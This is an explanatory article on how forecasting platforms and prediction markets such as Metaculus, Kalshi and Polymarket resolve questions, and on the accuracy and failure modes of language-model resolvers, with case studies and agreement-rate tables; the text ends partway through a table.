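# Language models as resolvers of ambiguous forecasting and evaluation questions

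## What it means to resolve a question

A forecasting question asks whether something will happen, usually by a set date, and people or computer programs answer it with a probability. Once the date has passed, someone has to decide what happened. This is called resolving the question, and whoever does it is the resolver. The resolver may be a staff member, a committee, a crowd of voters or, in recent years, a language model such as those behind ChatGPT. The answer is often clear. For example, Metaculus, a website that collects and scores public forecasts, asked whether US unemployment would stay above 5% through November 2021. The rate fell below 5% before then, so the question resolved No.

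Resolving a question differs from forecasting, which deals with events whose outcomes are still open. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), Kota argues that resolving is closer to fact-checking, because the resolver uses evidence to decide whether a past event met a set of rules.

A question's resolution criteria specify what counts as Yes, by what date and according to which sources. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract because forecasters rely on the text when they make predictions. If two careful readers interpret the text differently, one of them may well get a bad score through no fault of their own. The site's administrators therefore follow the written criteria wherever they can and treat a question's background notes only as context.

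A resolver can answer Yes or No, or annul the question if no fair decision is possible, in which case nobody's forecast on it is scored. Since April 2023, Metaculus has labelled such questions Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and Annulled when the facts are plain but the question gives no clear way to apply them. Both labels have the same effect on scoring, so "annulment" can refer to either. A resolver may also decide that it is too early to say. *Market Resolution*, by the pseudonymous 0xkowloon, lists the four answers accepted by UMA, the voting system behind the betting site Polymarket: Yes, No, unknown and too early.

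### Why every score depends on the verdict

A common yardstick for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, averaged over questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to Yes on question i, and oᵢ is the verdict, 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the verdict is Yes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is No.

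The "outcome" in the formula is whatever the resolver entered. Suppose an event happened but the resolver wrongly records No. A forecaster who gave it probability p then scores worse by 2p − 1 on that question. The difference is 0.80 for someone who gave 0.9 and 0.20 for someone who gave 0.6. Over a hundred questions, this one mistake shifts the gap between their average scores by 0.006 against the forecaster who was closer to the truth. That shift is large by the field's standards. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) compared two leading models of late 2025 and reported scores of 0.134 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.149 for GPT-5. Three mistakes of that size in a hundred questions, all against the better forecaster, would erase such a lead. Mistakes in both directions would partly cancel.

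### How people resolve questions now

At Metaculus, only administrators can resolve public questions. They may clarify the criteria while a question is open, mostly when it is new or when the change adds detail without altering the meaning, because a late clarification can hurt people who forecast on the old reading. They can also reverse a resolution they later find to be wrong. For a few unusually important questions, the criteria name an individual or small group, called a Resolution Council, to decide the resolution. Metaculus also set a policy, in its *Question Writing* guide, of rejecting any question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it was important enough to justify the work.

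Kalshi, an American exchange for contracts on future events, is overseen by the federal derivatives regulator and decides outcomes in-house. According to Kota, an operations team checks each outcome against sources fixed in advance, such as government statistics or league results, and an Outcome Review Committee handles the ambiguous cases. This is quick and makes it clear who is responsible, but traders have to trust a single company.

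Polymarket, where people trade on outcomes with cryptocurrency, hands most of its decisions to outsiders through UMA's "optimistic oracle". An oracle, in this trade, is any mechanism that feeds facts about the world into a financial contract. This one is optimistic because it accepts a proposed outcome unless someone pays to dispute it. Polymarket sets out the steps:

1. A proposer names the winning outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
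2. For two hours anyone can dispute the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the outcome stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
3. A dispute opens a second round with a new proposal.
4. If someone disputes that one too, the two sides argue on UMA's online forum for a day or two, and then holders of the UMA token vote for about two days.

A market settles about two hours after the proposal if nobody disputes it, and in four to six days if somebody does. During this process Polymarket can publish "additional context" on the market's rules, but this cannot change the basic intent of the question. For contracts on whether a price will go up or down, Polymarket skips the procedure and compares two readings from an automatic price feed.

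Polymarket's documentation still states that anyone can propose a resolution, but UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) announced a whitelist of proposers for Polymarket. By default, the whitelist is open to addresses with at least 20 proposals in three months and an accuracy above 95%. The 37 addresses that qualified at launch had been right in 99.7% of their proposals, compared with 85.8% for all other proposers. The whitelist probably reflects current practice better than the documentation does, because OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026) describes Polymarket's newer contracts as connecting to a "managed" version of the oracle, which keeps the proposal and dispute cycle and adds a layer of administration. Anyone can still dispute a proposal.

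UMA reports that about 1.3% of proposals are challenged, but the disputes can involve large markets. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) puts the trading volume of Polymarket's disputed events at $972 million. Disputes were still arising in December 2026, when a contract on activity in digital wallets attributed to Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, went to final review after challenges to two successive Yes proposals, as EconoTimes reported in *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*.

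In theory, voters stay honest because they vote in secret and those on the losing side are penalized. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column on prediction markets, describes the result as a contest in which everyone tries to vote with the winners. The truth is the natural answer to agree on, since each voter can find it without talking to the others. This works well for election results, but when the rule is ambiguous, voters have to guess how the others will read it, and those who guess wrong are penalized.

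### The Zelensky suit dispute

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, has worn military clothing through the war with Russia, even on formal occasions. In 2025 Polymarket offered a contract on whether he would wear a suit before July. Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* reproduces the rule. Yes required authentic photographs or video of him "wearing a suit", taken and released between May 22 and June 30. The rule did not define a suit, and it named "a consensus of credible reporting" as the source for the decision.

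On June 24 Zelensky wore a black jacket, a collared shirt and trousers, without a tie, to a NATO summit in The Hague. Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* described the jacket and trousers as apparently cut from the same cloth, in a somewhat less traditional shape than Western tailoring. The BBC called the outfit a black suit, and so did most outlets that covered the event, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute*.

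The Yes side thought the media's descriptions settled the question. One UMA community member told the others that the criteria "ask if the media believes it is a suit", and that their own opinions of the outfit were irrelevant. The No side pointed to the stylised cut, the missing tie and a precedent. In May Zelensky had worn a similar outfit to a meeting in Rome with the American vice-president, and UMA's voters had ruled that it was not a suit. But according to Astral Codex Ten, most news organisations had declined to call the outfit a suit the first time, and only later began to use the word. This weakens the precedent, because if the test was what reporters wrote, the same jacket could count as a suit in June even though it hadn't in May.

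The voters changed sides several times and ended on No. By then, trading on the contract had reached $242 million. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* found that more than 57% of that came in the last six days, after the contract should have been settled. Those late traders were betting on how the resolver would decide rather than on what Zelensky would wear.

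The Yes side had the better case on the text alone, because the rule mentioned press consensus but not earlier verdicts. But consistency also matters, and traders who knew how the May contract had ended had some reason to expect the same standard again. A menswear expert whom Wired consulted said that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but that most people would not think of it as one.

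Many of the losers accused large token holders of voting for their own bets. The Defiant reported that UMA's ten biggest voters held tokens equal to about 30% of the average turnout, and that all UMA tokens together were worth about $95 million, far less than the volume of this one contract. Volume counts the same money each time it changes hands, so the comparison overstates what anyone could have won. The Defiant found no proof of manipulation. UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion, and that voters want their tokens to rise in value, which a rigged system would prevent.

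That defence is weaker if the voters are also the bettors, and many are. In May 2026, Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* reported on a Wall Street Journal analysis of blockchain records, which linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome. These figures establish a conflict of interest in the system as a whole, but they do not show that it decided the suit vote.

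### Three sources of doubt

Wen and colleagues trace disputes to ambiguous wording, inconsistent reporting and events that are still unfolding. Resolvers benefit from separating missing facts, unclear wording and conflicting sources, because each calls for a different response.

Facts are missing when the evidence that would settle the question does not exist or has not come out. Bosse and colleagues generated one question that depended on official US data, but a government shutdown stopped the data collection. The wording was fine, so reading it more carefully would not have helped. A resolver can then wait, if the figures are likely to appear, or annul the question.

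A resolver can know every relevant fact and still be unable to resolve a question because its wording is unclear. In June 2026 the United States and Iran announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, while a $345 million Polymarket contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. The announcement was public, and the dispute was only over whether it met that requirement, as Dina reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (2026). A definition does not always help. Polymarket defined an invasion of Venezuela as an offensive "intended to establish control" over any part of the country. American forces then seized the president and left, and the US government said it would run the country, a claim it later walked back. The contract resolved No, and according to Astral Codex Ten, people who had bet on Yes were dissatisfied.

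Sources that the criteria allow can also give different answers. Kalshi had promised to settle a contract on the 2025 Oscars audience when a major news outlet published the figure. The New York Times printed one number within minutes of the ceremony and a higher one the next day, and Kalshi kept the first. More evidence only makes the problem worse. The resolver needs a rule for which answer takes precedence, and the criteria may not include one.

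The named source can also be wrong. Polymarket once resolved a question Yes because a think tank's map of the war in Ukraine showed, for a few hours, a Russian capture that had not happened. Under Metaculus' *Question Checklist*, a question resolves according to the true answer by default, unless its author specifies that it resolves according to the source.

Doubt about the facts can turn into doubt about the wording. Traders on Polymarket bet on whether the software company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any bitcoin by May 31, 2026. It sold 32 bitcoins in the last days of May and disclosed the sale on June 1, according to The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026). The public didn't know about the sale at the deadline, and once it was disclosed, the remaining question was whether the contract's wording required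 it to be public in time. In the suit case, the photographs supplied all the facts, and the doubt came from an undefined word and a conflict between the press and the earlier verdict.

### Marking an answer is the same task

Developers test language models partly with open-ended questions, whose answers have no single correct wording. A second model, the grader, often decides whether an answer is good enough using a rubric, which is a written list of what the answer must contain.

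Suppose a model is asked why the sky is blue, and the rubric requires the answer to state that air scatters short wavelengths of light more than long ones. The model answers, "Blue light bounces around in the atmosphere more than red light does." The rubric doesn't settle whether "bounces around" means the same as "scatters", or whether "blue" and "red" are close enough to "short wavelengths" and "long wavelengths". A lenient grader passes the answer and a strict one fails it, and each can defend the verdict from the rubric. The rubric serves as the resolution criteria and the answer as the evidence, and the model's final score is an average of such verdicts. Wording causes most of the difficulty here, more than it does in forecasting questions, because the grader already has the complete answer. But if the rubric also requires accuracy, the grader may have to look up facts, and its sources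 may disagree.

### Why hand the work to a model

Resolving questions carefully by hand takes a long time. Bosse and colleagues hired an expert forecaster to resolve 100 questions, and even with AI help, each took 13 minutes on average. At that pace, their full set of 1,499 questions would take one expert about 325 hours, or eight working weeks.

Large question sets are hard to avoid because each question yields only one outcome, and it takes many outcomes to distinguish a forecaster who correctly says 70% from one who wrongly says 60%. Astral Codex Ten estimates that Kalshi settles close to five thousand contracts a month. At 13 minutes each, that would occupy about seven people full time, which an exchange can afford but a small research group usually cannot. Kota reports that UMA's resolving bot costs roughly half a cent per question.

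Wen and colleagues also suggest that in disputes like the one over the suit, a model might reduce the bias and risk of manipulation that come with token voting. Although the model itself has no tokens or bets, the people who choose it and write its instructions may have both.

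## How a model gathers evidence and reaches a verdict

One of the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated in autumn 2025 was whether US Customs and Border Protection would report at least 800 pounds of fentanyl seized in November 2025. A person would look up the agency's monthly figures and compare two numbers. A language model has to go through the same steps, and it can go wrong at any of them:

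1. Parse the criteria. The question asks what the agency reports, so a newspaper's estimate does not count. "At least" means that exactly 800 pounds is enough for Yes.
2. Fix the time window. The seizures have to fall in November, but the agency can publish the total only afterwards. A release dated November may well cover October.
3. Search for evidence, on the open web or in the agency's own data.
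4. Check that the sources are admissible. If the first result is a news article that gives 830 pounds, the resolver still has to find the agency's figure, because the article may cover only one border or a different month.
5. Compare the facts with the criteria. A total of 790 pounds is close to the threshold, but it means No.
6. Give a verdict: Yes, No, annulment or too early to say.

Bosse and colleagues give this whole job to a single ReAct agent. A ReAct agent alternates between reasoning about what it still needs and using a tool such as web search, and it reads each result before choosing the next step. The prompt instructs the agent to read the criteria extremely literally and to keep looking for the source named in them, even after finding a snippet that suggests an answer.

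The agent then fills in three fields. The first is its verdict. The second is its argument, which should convince someone who has just lost money on the question and is looking for loopholes. The argument must include every link and the exact wording of every search. In the third field, the agent imagines that it made one subtle mistake and says where that might be. According to the prompt, the agent's score depends partly on how easily others can spot its errors.

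These fields make a verdict easier to check, but they don't ensure that the agent researches the question well. Bosse and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro for most of their resolving, and it tended to accept Google's search snippets at face value without verifying that the criteria allowed the source. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions. All five annulments came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which the system used only when the Gemini agents disagreed. The form may have made annulments even rarer, because its verdict field accepts only Yes or No and any reason for annulment has to go in the third field.

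### UMA's Truth Bot

The Optimistic Truth Bot (UMA, 2025) divides the work among several programs. Since March 2025 it has monitored Polymarket questions and posted recommended verdicts of Yes, No, 50-50 or Too Early on the social network X. The version UMA described that summer made no official proposals, so UMA could compare its answers with those of human proposers without risking money. If the bot starts making official proposals, UMA wants people to be able to challenge them.

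The design came out of earlier failures. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here’s How* (2025) describes a prototype from about a year earlier that scraped the web from a local computer and was right only about 60% of the time. The biggest obstacle was finding current, publicly verifiable information. The Truth Bot itself began as a single request to Perplexity, a search service that answers questions with citations. That version sometimes made up facts and did badly on prices and sports scores.

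In the later version, a small classifier called the router first labels each question as price, sports or general. If the question is about bitcoin's closing price on a certain day, the router sends it to Code-Runner, a solver that writes a short Python script to fetch the price from the Binance exchange and convert the time to the market's time zone. For a baseball game, a similar script fetches the score from a sports data service. UMA found these direct lookups faster and more reliable than searching the web.

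The router would label the fentanyl question "general" and send it to Perplexity. The prompt specifies a direct answer with citations, and a filter then deletes every sentence without a link. If the router's confidence in the label is low, it sends the question to both solvers.

A program called the Overseer checks the format and dates of each solver's answer and compares the answer with Polymarket's current price. When it rejects an answer, it writes a short note with the reason, such as a missing citation or a wrong time zone, and a suggested fix. The router adds the note to the solver's next prompt. After four failed rounds, the Overseer marks the question Too Early, and the loop waits five minutes before starting again. The bot needs the Too Early verdict because Polymarket requests an answer from the oracle when it creates a market, as UMA explains, which can be long before the event.

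UMA expects the loop to reach the right answer eventually, once the data exist, but it can do so only if at least one of the solvers can access them. If an agency released its figures only through an online form that neither solver could operate, the bot might keep answering Too Early long after the figures were public.

The citation filter can also pass a sentence whose linked page does not support it, and UMA lists no check that the market's rules accept the source. A news article with the wrong fentanyl total could get through unless the market price revealed the error.

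UMA acknowledges two other limits. First, the bot starts work only after a human has proposed an answer, because a proposal means that evidence probably exists. People therefore still decide when to look. Second, fans in a stadium can report a final score before it appears in any data feed.

### Chainlink's three modules

Chainlink, which supplies outside data to blockchain applications, tested a simpler design. *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025) describes three modules that run in order. The first rewrites the question to make its dates and conditions explicit. For example, it might turn "Did they win on Sunday?" into a question about a named team and a calendar date. The second finds relevant pages through a service such as Perplexity or Google's Gemini and downloads their full text, because the excerpts these services return can omit important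 details. The third uses that text to choose an outcome and records its reasoning so that a person can audit it.

This design puts every question through the same sequence of modules, with no overseer to send a bad answer back. If the first module gets a deadline wrong, the other two work from the wrong deadline. However, the first module analyzes the question in more depth than the Truth Bot's router, which mainly sorts questions.

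Vass and colleagues report consistent improvements when they rewrote questions with explicit dates, though they give no figure. Their model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, still had trouble with questions such as whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March. They attribute this to language models handling time poorly, but also point out that part of the difficulty lies in what is available online. Journalists write for human readers, who rarely want a count of tweets or the exact order of two announcements. Even a model that handled dates perfectly would need a complete list of the tweets to count them.

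### Evidence that the search misses

Kota gave three models identical evidence for each of 1,189 Kalshi questions, which makes it easier to tell where a wrong verdict came from. A program put each question into a fixed template, ran one search and collected up to ten sources. The models could not search again and had to answer Yes or No. They were prompted to use their best judgment if the evidence was ambiguous.

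One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of the 51st season of the American comedy show *Saturday Night Live*, which he did. The search returned ten sources about the season's confirmed hosts, and none mentioned him. All three models answered No, citing his absence from several credible lists, but a list of the hosts confirmed so far cannot rule out a later one. Kota notes that mistakes like this are hard to catch from the outside because the models had plenty of sources, cited them confidently and reasoned coherently.

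An agent that could search again would probably have found Powell by looking up his name together with the show's. But some evidence doesn't turn up in web searches, however many the agent runs. Bosse and colleagues asked whether the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control would add at least five people or organisations linked to Venezuela to its sanctions list between October 15 and December 31, 2025, under either of two executive orders. A resolver has to query the list and filter the entries by date, country and legal basis. The Gemini agents relied on Google results, which didn't show the additions, and got the question wrong.

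In January 2026 Bosse and colleagues reported that almost every agent they had tried was bad at filling in forms and search boxes, opening content that loads only after a click, and extracting particular values from long PDFs. The one exception was OpenAI's Operator, an agent that clicks and types in a web browser. This suggests that the problem was mostly the agents' tools rather than the models' understanding of what they found. Agents usually found what they needed elsewhere, because most data appear in several places, but they sometimes misread the secondhand reports.

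### Evidence from the wrong time

Kota's models were also asked whether the S&P 500 index had risen above 6,699.99 between March 19, 2025 and January 1, 2026. It had, but all ten of their sources were forecasts published in 2023 and 2024. The models were right not to treat forecasts as evidence of what the index did. They then answered No, as if the lack of actual prices showed that the index had stayed below the threshold.

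Kota classes this as an error of reasoning about time, but the search also contributed. Its date filter excluded anything published more than a day after the market's resolution date, so that the models would see only what a resolver could have known then, but it set no earliest date. Excluding everything from before March 19, 2025 would have removed all ten forecasts, and an empty result is a clearer warning than ten irrelevant articles. For prices, a direct lookup like Code-Runner's avoids the problem, and Kota recommends adding one.

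Date limits on searches are hard to enforce because a website can change a page without changing the publication date it displays. A search limited to March can therefore return text written in June. For this reason, *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) uses AskNews, which supplies news articles with reliable publication times, instead of general search engines.

Wen and colleagues tested models on disputed Polymarket contracts and instructed them to search only for information from before UMA's decision. This instruction is weaker than a filter, because a model may still find a later article that reports UMA's ruling and copy the verdict instead of working it out. A resolver in daily use has less need for such a cutoff, since later reports often clarify the facts, although a question's criteria may exclude those reports.

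### A misread rule and a demand for proof

A model can also reach the wrong verdict when it has the right sources. One Kalshi market was about whether "Star" would appear on Taylor Swift's album *The Life of a Showgirl*. The criteria contained rules for matching words in lyrics, so the question was whether the word occurs in a song. The correct verdict was Yes, but all three of Kota's models answered No. One thought the question was whether a performer or contributor named Star appears on the album, and it answered with a confidence of 0.75. The other two based their answers on the lyric sources, which they reported did not contain the word.

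The two errors, both of which Kota calls hallucination, have different remedies. The first model invented a reading of the rule. The other two may never have seen the full lyrics, because the system gave the models short highlights from each source instead of whole pages. They could have missed the word if it appeared elsewhere in an article. Downloading complete pages, as Chainlink does, might have corrected those two models but would not have helped the first.

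All three models wrongly answered No to a market question on whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law before January 1, 2027 would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The sources put the cuts in the House bill at about $625 billion and indicated that the Senate bill would cut over $200 billion more, or roughly $825 billion in total. The models recognised that the Senate bill would probably exceed the threshold, but they answered No because no source stated that a bill had become law.

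The models had a point, because the rule required a law and estimates for two bills do not prove that either was enacted. But even if no bill had become law yet, No was the wrong verdict, because one still could before the 2027 deadline. The right verdict was "too early", which Kota's prompt did not offer as a choice. A person, or an agent free to search, would have checked whether the president had signed a bill, which is easy to find out.

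Kota proposes letting models abstain when there is too little evidence. This would probably help with the questions about the index and the Medicaid bill, where the models identified that something was missing but still had to choose an answer. It would help less with the Powell question, where the models treated the evidence as sufficient.

Kota illustrates each kind of failure but doesn't count how often it occurs. An experiment by Wen and colleagues gives an indirect hint that evidence causes more trouble than wording. They showed four models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket contracts, half of which had ended in a dispute, and asked whether each contract was one of the disputed ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from incomplete evidence, conflicting reports and slow official confirmation. The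 low accuracy may also mean that the models overlooked ambiguities that traders with money at stake later found.

### When finding nothing supports No

In several of these cases the model found no report of an event and concluded that it had not happened. Resolvers need this inference because a No verdict on many questions requires establishing that something did not happen. Bosse and colleagues give an American attack on Greenland as a safe case, because everyone would hear about it. One of their hard cases is whether the EU or Italy would formalise financing or publish a tender for an East African extension of the Blue-Raman undersea cable by the end of 2025. A tender notice could appear on a procurement website without any newspaper mentioning it.

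Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability of the event before the search, and r the probability that the search would turn up a report if the event had happened. Assuming that there are no false reports, the probability that the event happened even though the search found nothing is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

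About 29% of Bosse and colleagues' questions resolved Yes, so p = 0.3 is a reasonable starting point. For a heavily covered event, r might be 0.99, and the formula gives a 0.004 probability of Yes. For an obscure tender, r might be only 0.3, and the probability is 0.23. A resolver that answers No in cases like the tender will be wrong almost a quarter of the time.

The value of r depends on the search as well as the event. The hosts of *Saturday Night Live* get plenty of press coverage, yet Kota's single query missed one. Few people write about individual entries on the Treasury's sanctions list, so a Google search may easily miss them. But the list itself is public, and a resolver that queries it correctly and finds fewer than five matching names can answer No with confidence. Before answering No because it found no report, a resolver should work out where a report would have appeared and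 check whether it looked there. The agent should also have to list its searches, as Bosse and colleagues require, so that a human checker can see which places it never tried.

A resolver that answers No by default is hard to detect, because No is usually the right answer. In Bosse and colleagues' set, 71% of the questions resolved No, so a resolver that found no evidence and always answered No would still get most of them right. They also observed that questions on whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolve No.

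### Checking an earlier version of a page

Even when a model finds the right page, the page may have changed since the period the question covers. Bosse and colleagues asked whether the US Department of Transportation would list any 2025 grants from its road-safety programme, Safe Streets and Roads for All, on the programme's awards pages between October 15 and December 31, 2025. Their agents resolved the questions in mid-January 2026, when the live site showed only its current contents.

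Gemini 3 Pro opened the current website, noticed a "last updated" date that fell within the window, and resolved the question without further checks. If the date is accurate, nobody has changed the page since, so anything on it in January was also there at the end of December. But Dai and colleagues warn that websites do not always update the date when they change the content. The date also does not show whether the awards were already on the page before October 15, which matters if "list" means adding them during the window.

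Claude Opus 4.5's behaviour depended on the prompt. In some runs it recognised that it could not verify the answer. In others it found snapshots from the period in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old copies of web pages. Dated copies are much better evidence than a date stamp, but this method works only if the archive saved the page at the right times. Prompting made less difference to Gemini 3 Pro, which followed instructions so poorly that, according to Bosse and colleagues, its users largely have to work within its default behaviour.

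### Resolvers from late 2026

Two systems from autumn 2026 deal with some of these problems. Dai and colleagues built theirs for a test in which models write small questions whose answers should help predict a larger outcome, such as a recession. Nobody trades on most of these questions, so the researchers needed their own resolver. It runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, searches AskNews and reports whether a question can be resolved. If it can, the resolver answers Yes or No and gives the time when sufficient evidence appeared. Claude Sonnet 5 then checks that time against the public evidence. People who checked a sample by hand agreed with the system more than nine times in ten.

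In *Whether Is Not When* (2026), Fan, Sun and Zhao studied whether Polymarket's prices give early warning of wars and other crises. They needed to know when the first report satisfying each contract's rule appeared, so they used Composer 2.5, the agent model of the code editor Cursor, with web access. Their prompt requires separate entries for when an event happened and when the public could read about it. The agent has to open every page it relies on and explain how it established each time. If a page was updated later, the agent must state whether the passage it quotes was in the first version.

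Under the prompt, the agent also must not accept evidence that only comes close to meeting a rule. For instance, a report that someone launched missiles does not satisfy a rule that missiles must enter Israeli airspace. When the agent cannot find something, it must leave the entry empty rather than guess.

Fan and colleagues ran every search twice, independently, and used a third search to settle disagreements. The first two agreed to within five minutes for only about half of the events. The researchers then dropped events that failed other checks or whose times still differed by more than six hours, which left 208. The dates for those events reproduced Polymarket's verdicts in 98% of the related markets. An error of an hour or two rarely matters when a deadline falls at the end of a day. But the 98% figure excludes the events where the searches did worst, and all the events had happened,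 so the agent never had to establish that something had not happened.

Together, these designs let the resolver gather its own evidence, decline to answer, and distinguish when an event happened from when it was reported. Kota's models had none of these advantages. Neither study tests whether agents can now handle forms and databases. Dai and colleagues' resolver depends on news articles, so it could miss a sanctions entry that no journalist had covered. Fan and colleagues chose events that a single report could settle and left out those that depended on maps. Operator was already an exception to the limit on forms and databases in January, so newer agents that control a browser may well be able to query the Treasury's list. The undersea cable question would still be difficult, because the agent would first have to work out which of many procurement sites might carry the notice.

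## How often model verdicts match human verdicts on forecasting questions

Researchers usually test a model resolver on questions that people have also resolved, counting how often the verdicts match. The share that match is called the agreement rate, and the human or official verdict is called the reference verdict.

Published agreement rates run from 71% to 96%, but they come from very different tests. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used Perplexity to supply outcomes for questions they had generated from news articles. Vass and colleagues ran Chainlink's three modules on large Polymarket contracts, and UMA (2025) tracked its Truth Bot on contracts as they came up for settlement. Bosse and colleagues paid an expert to check their resolver. Wen and colleagues tested models only on disputed contracts.

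| Test | Questions | Resolver | Reference verdict | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paleka and colleagues | Generated from news articles | Perplexity | The researchers' own checks | Over 95% |
| Vass and colleagues | 1,660 outcomes on Polymarket | GPT-4o | Polymarket's recorded outcome | 89.3% |
| UMA | Over 3,000 markets, mainly Polymarket's | Truth Bot | UMA's human verdicts | About 78% |
| Bosse and colleagues | 100 of 1,499 generated questions | Gemini 3 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.5 as tiebreaker | One expert | 96% |
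| Wen and colleagues | 259 disputed Polymarket contracts | Five models, separately | UMA's final outcome | 71.4% to 89.6% |

Apart from Wen and colleagues, each group tested a system it had put together itself.

### Questions screened for clarity

Bosse and colleagues generated 14,073 questions and kept 1,499, or about one in nine. One agent rated how clearly each question could be resolved, and only questions with the top grade passed. Another agent judged whether a web agent like itself could resolve the question automatically, and only questions rated "very certainly" passed. This second filter affects the agreement rate most, because it removes many of the questions the resolver would have failed on.

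Three Gemini 3 Pro agents then researched each question, one of them with a different prompt. They agreed on all but 131 questions, which went to Claude Opus 4.5. When the expert resolved a random sample of 100 questions, the system's verdict differed on four. The system gave one wrong Yes and one wrong No, and it answered two questions that the expert annulled. It matched the expert on 95 (98%) of the 97 questions that the expert answered Yes or No.

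Bosse and colleagues estimate the error rate at 4.9% rather than 4%. They start from the assumption that every error rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary error and one imaginary correct verdict to the sample:

(4 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 4.9%

The 95% interval for the error rate runs from 1.6% to 9.8%. Across all 1,499 questions, the estimate is about 73 wrong verdicts, with a plausible range of 24 to 147. Narrowing the margin to two percentage points either way would require about 460 checked questions, or roughly 100 hours of work at the expert's pace of 13 minutes each.

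The expert also worked with AI assistance. If the assistant and the resolver both missed the same database entry, their verdicts would match and the error would go uncounted. The 96% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often two careful people agree on these questions, which a second expert working without AI would have shown. The resolver is about as good as a person if two experts agree on 97% of questions, but clearly worse if they agree on 99.9%.

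Paleka and colleagues' resolver is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how strongly screening questions can affect a result. They wrote 221 questions from news articles, then had GPT-4o produce thousands more by changing names and places, so that a question about a Tesla software upgrade in China became one about Ford in the United States. Perplexity searched the web for each outcome, and the researchers discarded any question that it could not resolve or where its verdict contradicted the source article. This removed 2,095 of 4,762 questions (44%), so the resolver should do well on those that remained.

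The figure of over 95% also seems to describe the questions before GPT-4o altered them. Those were probably easier to resolve, since each came from an article about the event. An altered question might ask whether Ford carried out an upgrade similar to Tesla's, and a journalist covering Tesla's has no reason to mention that Ford did not.

In half of the cases where Perplexity's verdict looked wrong, web sources contradicted each other and the researchers could not tell which answer was right. Because some recorded outcomes might be wrong, they scored forecasts with the Brier score instead of the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the recorded outcome. A few wrong verdicts can dominate an average logarithmic score. If a forecaster gives 99% to an event that happens and the resolver wrongly records No, the logarithmic score for that question is 4.6,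 and it would be 6.9 for a forecast of 99.9%. The Brier score for the 99% forecast is 0.98, and it can never exceed 1.

### Ordinary markets

Vass and colleagues used only Polymarket contracts with more than $100,000 in trading. This selection is closer to what a working resolver would face, although big contracts attract more press coverage than small ones. GPT-4o matched the recorded outcome on 99.7% of sports questions, 85.0% of cryptocurrency questions and 84.3% of political questions. A football game has an official result that many outlets repeat. The system had more trouble with complicated financial thresholds and with political events that had no clear end point.

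The overall figure of 89.3% therefore depends heavily on the share of sports questions in the set. If the three categories made up the whole set, sports questions were a little under a third of it. With no change in the model, the system would have scored about 86% if 10% of the questions had been about sports, and about 94% if 60% had been.

UMA tested the Truth Bot on live markets, so it could not look up how a market had ended. By June 2025 it had processed over 3,000 markets and was right on about 78% of them. Accuracy rose to 95% when UMA left out results of "too early" and 50-50. UMA attributes the gap to the bot's caution, since it avoids any answer it cannot fully defend. The 78% figure makes the bot look more dangerous than it was, because too much caution delays a payout, whereas a wrong Yes can send the money to the wrong people. But 95% overstates how much work the bot could take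 over, since someone else still has to resolve the questions it answers with "too early".

The bot's accuracy also varied by subject. It was right on 99.3% of sports and asset-price markets, where it could fetch the result directly. It was right on 72% of markets about whether or how often someone would say a certain word, even excluding the "too early" cases. One such market was about how many times Donald Trump would say "steel mill" at a rally in Pittsburgh. For these markets, the bot had to find the right video, get a transcript and count, and the transcripts were often poor.

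UMA compares the bot with human proposers, whose assertions go undisputed 98.2% of the time. That rate can differ from the accuracy of human answers, because a wrong answer may go unnoticed and a right one may be disputed, but the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) treats the two as the same. The 20-point gap between the bot's percentage and the human proposers' is therefore not a gap in accuracy.

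### Disputed contracts

Wen and colleagues tested five models with web search on disputed Polymarket contracts. In October 2025 they downloaded records of 140,582 markets, found 558 with at least one dispute, and kept the 259 that also had a recorded final resolution. They gave each model every contract three times and counted its majority answer as its verdict.

| Model | Agreed with UMA | Same answer in all three runs |
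|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 232 (89.6%) | 227 (87.6%) |
| Qwen Max | 231 (89.2%) | 249 (96.1%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 228 (88.0%) | 248 (95.8%) |
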